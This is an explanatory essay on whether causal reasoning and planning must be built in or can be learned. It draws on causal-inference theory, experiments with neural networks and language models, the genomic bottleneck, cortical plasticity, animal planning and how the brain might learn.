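Suppose two lights are both on 40% of the time and both off 40% of the time. Light A is on alone 10% of the time, and so is light B. The first light could be switching on the second, the second could be switching on the first, or a hidden timer could be affecting both. All three explanations can produce exactly these figures, so a longer record of the lights wouldn't help. Switching them on by hand would:

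| Explanation | B is on after someone switches A on | A is on after someone switches B on |
|---|---|---|
| A affects B | 80% | 50% |
| B affects A | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden timer affects both | 50% | 50% |

Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that even complete knowledge of the statistical relationships among variables is almost never enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions. A learner also needs either assumptions or data from interventions. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) note that people, too, often learn little from correlations when they lack background knowledge, even with a lot of data.

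Judea Pearl has argued that machine learning systems that only fit observed data can learn only associations. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues in reply that passive data can still include interventions. Someone who reads a laboratory notebook learns passively, but the notebook describes experiments. She can also learn from it how to do experiments, and then apply the method to something the notebook doesn't cover.

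In one experiment, a network was trained to imitate an expert. In each example, the expert changed five variables one at a time to see the effects, then chose the best intervention for raising a particular variable. The network never acted during training. The fourth variable had no influence on the fifth in any training example, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on it in the test.

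The network still earned close to the highest possible reward by running the experiments, discovering the new influence and using it. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever test had given the highest value, or strategies based on correlations. In another experiment with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the network learned to test just those five, including in combinations it had never seen. But it had to be able to intervene during the test, because observing alone wasn't enough.

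Explanations can also provide information that outcomes don't. In one task, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when the features were separated. A parent's explanation, such as "it's too heavy", may help a child in a similar way.

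The imitating network learned from a teacher that already reasoned perfectly about causes, much as the searchless chess network learned from Stockfish. Dasgupta and colleagues' network had no such teacher and learned from very simple problems, with a reward at the end of each one.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Both networks coped with systems they hadn't seen. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that copes with enough changes must have some form of causal model.

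The two lights illustrate the proof. Suppose a woman wins a point if she correctly guesses whether B is on, without seeing either light. She knows that a technician has switched A on with probability q, and has otherwise switched B off. If A affects B as in the table, B is on with probability 0.8q. She should guess "on" when this is above 0.5, or when q is above 0.625. Someone who sees her guesses change at 0.625 can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to get 0.8, and so learn how strongly A affects B, even if the woman has never thought about causes.

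Richens and Everitt extend this method to every variable that affects the agent's payoff. They measure an agent's mistakes by its regret, which is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If its regret is never more than δ after any of the changes they consider, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct a causal model that satisfies

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

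Here P is the true probability that a variable has the value v, given its direct causes, and P′ is the reconstructed probability. The error limit γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good choices after such changes.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't see, and with random mixtures of these changes. It must also know which change has happened, and the best choice must sometimes depend on the environment. The theorem excludes some finely balanced environments, in which a cause makes no difference to the expected payoff.

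The result also assumes that the agent's choice can't affect its payoff by changing the environment, just as the woman's guess doesn't change the lights. This excludes most planning, where an action such as a move in a maze changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work on this extension.

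The theorem doesn't show how an agent represents its causal model. The information could be in an explicit diagram, or spread across many connections that nobody would recognise as one. Although the title uses the word "learn", the proof works from the agent's choices, however the agent acquired them, so it also applies to an animal born with the right responses. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, because if the training data fit several causal explanations, the agent may have no way to find the right one.

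People probably don't fully meet the conditions, since they make systematic mistakes even when reasoning about three variables. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge, which seems to describe people better.

### Language models and the "causal parrot" objection

Language models learn mostly from text, so they are a large test of what passive learning can do. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that these models can't reason causally. A model may answer that smoking causes cancer because many texts say so, without being able to work out what smoking does. They suggested that the models' successes come from repeating causal facts in this way, and found that the models of the time weren't good even at that.

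Some other early results support them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models performed much worse on causal questions newer than their training data. It also cites a 2022 study in which GPT-3 and PaLM, an early Google model, couldn't work out a causal structure from observations.

A better test uses a system that no text describes. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, a game in which colour, shape or texture determined the right object, and the model could change an object's features to find out which. They showed it four examples in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two features, then tested it on the third. It succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Its success, even with this considerable help, is evidence against the claim that such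 models can only recite.

Later tests used versions of the blicket detector. In some versions, any one of the right objects turns the machine on, and in others the machine needs all of them together. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models reliably recognised the "any" rule but missed the "all" rule, as adults often do. Young children are more open to both rules.

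Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults and six language models run their own tests on four objects. These are the shares that identified both the right objects and the right rule:

| Participant | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
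| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues point out that even strong models generally did worse than the top people on the "all" rule, but the researchers had selected those people for getting everything right.

The difference between the rules could come from how much testing each one needs rather than from a bias. If one object turns the machine on by itself, the learner knows at once that it is a cause. If two objects turn it on together, either one might have been enough, so she needs more tests. Adults ran an average of 9.6 tests for the "all" rule and 6.4 for the "any" rule.

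Adults also did better when they chose the tests. With the "all" rule, 69% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests. In a third group, who proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, only 12% succeeded. Adults had done worse than preschoolers in earlier studies, where the adults could only watch. Samiei and colleagues think adults expect one cause to be enough by default, but can overcome this expectation by testing their own ideas. Young children seem to hold the expectation less strongly, so adults may well have learned it, and language models could have learned something similar from text.

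Language models don't share every human error. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compared people with four models on problems in which two causes share an effect, like bad sleep and missed lunches in the headache example. GPT-3.5's answers were often nonsensical, but GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude often came closer to the correct answers than people did.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most explained away correctly and rarely violated independence. Newer, larger models gave nearly the same answers when the researchers changed the wording or added irrelevant text. These results are some evidence that people's errors come from how they calculate, perhaps by imagining too few cases, and not just from patterns they have learned. But people also seemed to allow for causes the problem didn't mention. The instructions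 didn't tell them to ignore such causes, so some of their apparent errors may have been reasonable.

Correct answers to a described problem only partly rebut the objection that language models parrot their training text, because textbooks contain many similar problems. Finding an unknown rule by experiment is better evidence against it. The models could still have learned how to test a rule from text, but a person who learned scientific method from a book could also use it to discover something new.

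### From trained learners to children

Together, these experiments make a good deal of causal reasoning learnable in principle:

| Ability | Who learned it | What the learner started with or received |
|---|---|---|
| General principles about interventions | Goodman and colleagues' ideal learner | A logical language, a method of inference and clues to interventions |
| Choosing useful tests, telling seeing from doing, and judging what would have happened | Dasgupta and colleagues' network | Simple systems and rewards for correct predictions |
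| Experimenting on a new system and using the results | Lampinen and colleagues' network | Demonstrations by a perfect expert |
| Finding an unknown rule by experiment | GPT-5 | Text by people who reason about causes, and further training |

Byrnes's guess that causality isn't built in is therefore plausible if children can recognise interventions. They probably can, since they can usually tell when they have moved something themselves.

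However, these learners get far more practice than a child does. Dasgupta and colleagues trained their network for 10 million steps in batches of 1,024. This could amount to about 10 billion individual steps, or more than 300 years at one per second. A two-year-old who can find a blicket from indirect evidence may therefore need a better learning method, more built-in help, or both.

The networks' problems also differed from a child's. The networks had a handful of variables, already separated and measured, and it was clear when one had changed. A child has to decide what the variables are. She may notice a noise and a moving toy, but not the draught that moved it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, note that even existing benchmarks for AI scientists don't explicitly include hidden influences, measurement errors and unrepresentative samples, all of which are common in real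 research.

Children have some advantages too. They see and touch things, choose many of their own actions, watch other people act, and hear explanations suited to what they are doing. They also encounter many different systems, and variety helped Goodman and colleagues' learner more than repeated practice with a few systems did.

A fairer comparison would give a general learner only the kind and amount of experience that a child has. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) takes a step in this direction by testing "baby" language models, which learn from relatively little text, on tasks based on child psychology, including a blicket problem that requires indirect evidence. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, larger versions of these models do better, but they are still far from revising hypotheses flexibly. Their failure doesn't show that a child would need a built-in notion of cause,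 because the models have only read about objects and have never pushed one to see what it does.

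## What the genome could specify, and how the brain learns

A child may need less practice than these networks because she has more built-in help. That help would have to come from her genome, either directly or through the way her brain develops. The genome is far too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually, but it might still be large enough to specify a planning algorithm.

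### A wiring list wouldn't fit

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, the figure in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), and roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36.3 bits. A list of every synapse's target would therefore need

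10¹⁴ × 36.3 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is nearly 600,000 times the genome's capacity, and it leaves out how strong each connection is.

A genome can have room to specify every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect to which takes about 90,000 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

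In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that the genome encodes rules for wiring up a brain, which get around the mismatch between the genome's size and the amount of wiring to be specified. He calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He thinks that most animal behaviour comes from such rules rather than from learning, so he doesn't take the human figures to mean that people have to learn nearly everything. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

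Zador also explains why evolution would favour such abilities. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and a rival starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed. Learning is worthwhile when surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are. By the same reasoning, an animal might inherit a way of making plans, though it could not inherit a plan for tomorrow's route.

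### Short rules and short programs

A short rule can specify a lot of wiring. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. The spacetime attractor is also fairly regular because, apart from its map, it repeats one design for each future moment.

A search procedure doesn't take much code either. Suppose a bare tree search needs 10,000 characters at 8 bits each, and each weight in a trained network needs 16 bits. The sizes compare as follows:

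| What the genome would have to hold | Bits | Compared with the genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A short tree-search program | 80,000 | 0.001% |
| The 2024 chess transformer, with 270 million weights | 4.3 billion | 70% |
| GPT-3, with 175 billion weights | 2.8 trillion | 450 times |
| The target of every synapse in a human brain | 3.6 quadrillion | Nearly 600,000 times |

The argument from capacity is therefore strong against inheriting a large body of detailed knowledge, and very weak against inheriting a procedure.

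However, a program is short partly because the computer already supplies memory, arithmetic and a way to repeat instructions. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue that DNA directly encodes only how readily particular molecules bind to each other, rather than a blueprint or a program. Together, these binding tendencies influence which genes are active in which cells, and so how the embryo grows. No stretch of DNA could contain the instruction "choose the move with the highest score". Evolution would have to find binding tendencies that led the embryo to grow a circuit with that effect, and nobody knows how much DNA it would take to specify them.

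The developmental instructions could also be shorter than expected. Mitchell and Cheney discuss the comparison of the genome to a cake recipe, which doesn't have to describe the chemistry of baking. Similarly, growing cells organise themselves to a large extent, and the genome only has to set the conditions. The length of a program is therefore a poor guide to the length of the developmental instructions, which could be longer or shorter.

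Zador gives another example of a short rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays the game as well as possible. This rule leaves the whole search for that network to some other process. If a genome contained a similar rule, the resulting player would still be a learned approximation.

### Squeezing trained networks through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much of a trained network a much smaller "genome" could reproduce. They gave every unit in the network a binary label, which stands for the molecules on a neuron's surface. The genome was a second network that took the labels of two units and returned the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, trained the genome to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the genome, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well a rebuilt network performed before it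 had any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Before training | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times | 76% correct | 89% correct |

Guessing would give 10% in each case. In the video game BeamRider, the rebuilt network played almost perfectly from the start at about 3,500-fold compression.

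Compression sometimes improved what the network learned. A simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way often moved forward in odd ways, such as gliding on its back. The version rebuilt after 4.9-fold compression ran normally, and it adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. Shuvaev and colleagues think the bottleneck keeps simple, reusable patterns and discards peculiar ones.

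But the rebuilt networks mostly had a head start. On the photographs, they improved no faster than ordinary networks that had reached the same level. A network rebuilt from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. The method is also biologically unrealistic, because what the large network learns feeds back into its genome, whereas the DNA that parents pass on doesn't include what they have learned. And recognising a digit is a mapping from situations to answers, so these results show that a small genome can hold a skill, but not that it can hold a planner.

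*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to what a planner needs. The network reads a string of ones and zeros and has to keep track of the most recent digits, for example to report whether the last 40 contain an odd or even number of ones. It consists of copies of one module, and a small generator with three layers of 16 units produces the connections between them. These connections worked as well as directly trained ones and were far more repetitive. Across modules, two to four basic patterns usually reproduced 90% of their structure, compared with 21 to 26 for the directly trained connections. A compact description can therefore produce a working memory for sequences. However, the researchers trained the generator with gradient descent, so they didn't show that evolution could find such a description.

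*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) describes networks that grow from a compact genome. They had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired networks, but the comparison included only 65 competent random networks, and the two groups also had different weight distributions.

### One learner for the whole cortex

Most of Zador's examples could be right even if the cortex has to learn almost everything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes again divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. He thinks the learning part, over 90% of the brain by volume, is useless until it has learned something. The steering part, which includes the brainstem, works from the start, so it could produce much of newborn mammals' behavior. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching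 birds and connects directly to one for running away. Byrnes complains that Zador never considers this division.

A brain that learns from scratch can still have a lot of built-in structure. Byrnes lists algorithms for updating and querying what the brain has stored, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns. A child born with an algorithm for running a world model forward would still have to learn the model before using the algorithm.

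Byrnes's main anatomical argument is that the cortex looks much the same throughout, although its areas handle things as different as vision, language and planning. A single learning algorithm with different inputs could produce this variety, as transformers do when they learn to handle text, images or music. The cortex does vary in its number of layers, mostly between three and six, and one study distinguished 180 areas. Byrnes replies that there is a gradual transition between the three-layered and six-layered types. Every intermediate form has to work, which is possible if the two types are settings of the same algorithm but not if they are unrelated algorithms.

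Cortical regions also appear to develop from a shared starting point. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes the early cortex as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Molecular gradients then mark out regions, and neural activity helps form the finer structures within them.

*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes experiments on newborn ferrets that tested how far a brain area's input determines its function. Researchers destroyed part of a midbrain area that normally receives signals from the eyes, and cut the auditory input to the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory part of the thalamus. The ferrets later learned to respond to visual stimuli mainly through this route, and lost the ability when researchers destroyed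 the rewired auditory cortex.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the rewired area guided behaviour but doubt that it had taken on a new function. The ferrets only had to detect a visual stimulus, which an auditory area might do by applying its usual, fairly generic computation to a new kind of signal. The result still provides some support for a common algorithm, but it doesn't show that any piece of cortex can learn any task.

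Studies of blind people give mixed evidence. The primary visual cortex of people born blind takes part in understanding and producing language, according to *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex*. It's hard to see how evolution could have prepared it for that. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* attributes the change to Hebbian learning, a simple rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Comparisons with sighted people may overstate the effect, because *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* found that the difference came partly from sighted people, whose visual cortex became less active when they heard words.

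Yet many visual areas keep their usual specialities without sight. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* reviews evidence that the area for visual motion responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people, and that areas for faces, tools and scenes respond to sounds or objects of the same categories. Visual experience can't have produced this arrangement. One likely explanation is that people inherit some of the long-range connections, which determine what information each area receives and where its output goes.

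The hippocampus also combines innate and learned structure. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, neurons that respond to particular places appear immediately, but the map they form depends on where the pups are. Zador describes this as innate scaffolding for learned maps. Planning could work the same way.

All this makes it unlikely that the cortex contains an inherited organ specialised for planning, since the prefrontal cortex is built from much the same circuitry as the rest. But the whole cortex could still share a general procedure for querying memory that happens to be good for planning, which is close to what Byrnes proposes.

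### Planning in other animals

Some animals seem to prepare for needs they don't yet have. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans chose a suitable tool, carried it away and brought it back up to 14 hours later to get food. The following year, Caroline Raby and colleagues found that scrub-jays stored food in a compartment where they had previously gone without breakfast. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens saved tools and tokens for later use.

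These results may not require planning. An animal that has often used a tool to get food might come to value the tool itself and so keep it. In 2018, Johan Lind showed that a simulated animal that learned this way, with no world model, could reproduce the main findings from apes and ravens. The scrub-jays' behaviour is harder to explain this way, because nobody had rewarded them for storing food in the right compartment.

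If these animals do plan, they don't need language or human culture for it. Adult orangutans live mostly alone, which is a problem for Schmied's theory that planning depends on strong social rewards, although the young spend years with their mothers. Planning in birds would fit either a built-in or a learned origin. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, and they have no six-layered neocortex. Evolution may have produced a planner twice, or it may have produced two capable learners that both discovered how to plan.

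Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver proposed in 2020 that life on land made planning useful. An animal underwater usually can't see far, so when it notices a predator, it has little time to do more than react quickly. Mugan and MacIver simulated prey that either imagined possible futures or followed habits. Planning helped little in conditions like those underwater and most in savanna-like landscapes, where patches of cover alternate with open ground and a moving animal can choose when to be visible.

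The simulation explains why natural selection might favour planning, but the researchers gave the prey its planning method. A species under this pressure could evolve a built-in search algorithm, or a greater ability to learn and a longer childhood.

### Whether the brain does gradient descent

The learned view also requires a brain that can learn well enough. Artificial networks rely on backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. For a unit in a middle layer, the calculation is

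unit's error = slope × Σ (weight to each later unit × that unit's error)

where the slope measures how strongly the unit's output responds to its input. Suppose the slope is 1 and the unit feeds two others through weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and their errors are 0.8 and 0.3. Its own error is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34. A computer can look up the two weights, but a synapse mainly carries signals one way. The brain would need a separate return path with the same strengths, and would have to keep the two matched as learning changed them. This is the weight transport problem.

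Learning is much easier with only one adjustable layer because, as Byrnes notes, each synapse can then change according to its own activity and a shared error signal. He suggests that parts of the brain learn this way after first mixing their inputs at random in a very large layer of cells. Some of the mixtures will be useful by chance, and the next layer can learn which ones. The cerebellum has about 50 billion cells that seem to do this mixing. If their detailed wiring is random, whatever uses their output has to learn how, because the genome could not encode what a given cell will respond to.

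Some methods can train several layers without matched return paths. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that fixed, random return connections can be enough. With return strengths of 0.3 and 0.1 in the example, the unit would receive 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.27, which at least has the right sign. Random strengths won't always give the right sign at first, but the forward weights gradually adjust until the return signals become useful. In later tests, the method did much worse than backpropagation on large sets of images.

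In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that feedback from higher brain areas shifts the activity of lower ones towards a better answer. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without this feedback would then serve as its error signal, so the brain wouldn't need a separate system for carrying errors.

Yuhang Song and colleagues suggested in 2024 that neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and that their connections then change to make this activity more likely. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day an injured ear stops it from hearing the water, though it can still smell the fish. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect the smell less. In their method, other connections change at the same time to protect the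 correct expectation. The method learned better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from few examples. O'Reilly's proposal that the neocortex learns from errors in its predictions is a related idea.

William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported in 2025 that a single neuron uses more than one learning rule, a finding these theories need to explain. They followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on a neuron's upper branches grew stronger if they were active together with their neighbours, while changes to synapses on its lower branches depended more on whether the neuron itself fired.

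Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT looked for error signals suited to individual neurons. They connected a few neurons in a mouse's brain to a pattern on a screen, so that activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target and activity in another turned it away. The neurons' upper branches carried signals about error and reward that had opposite signs in the two groups, and disrupting these signals impaired learning. A single reward signal broadcast to the whole brain couldn't differ between the groups in this way. But each neuron affected the screen directly, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain can pass errors back through many layers.

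The learned view doesn't depend on any particular theory of how the brain learns. It needs only some rule that improves a large network with experience, and people's ability to learn chess or a new language shows that the brain has one. So proof that the brain can't do backpropagation wouldn't show that planning is built in. The more important question is how much a rule can learn from as little practice as a child gets.

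### Evolution as a slow outer search

The brain wiring a child is born with may itself be the result of something like training. Zador describes an inner loop, in which an animal learns during its life, nested in an outer loop, in which individuals whose genomes wire up better brains leave more offspring over generations. He argues that training an artificial network corresponds to both loops, so comparing it only with a child's learning is misleading. Training a network from random weights has to make up for hundreds of millions of years of evolution as well as for what a child learns.

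The genome limits how much the outer loop can pass on to the child. A general learning rule would fit easily. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021), for example, imitates this arrangement on computers, using an outer search for simple rules by which a large network can then adapt. The theory that the prefrontal cortex learns how to learn has the same structure, but with both loops running within a single life.

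A planner that evolved would still count as built in. But AlphaGo's engineers understood tree search and wrote it out cleanly, while evolution, like gradient descent, keeps whatever works well enough. An inherited planner could therefore be as approximate and full of shortcuts as a learned one. People's habit of abandoning plans that begin with a large loss could be one of these shortcuts.
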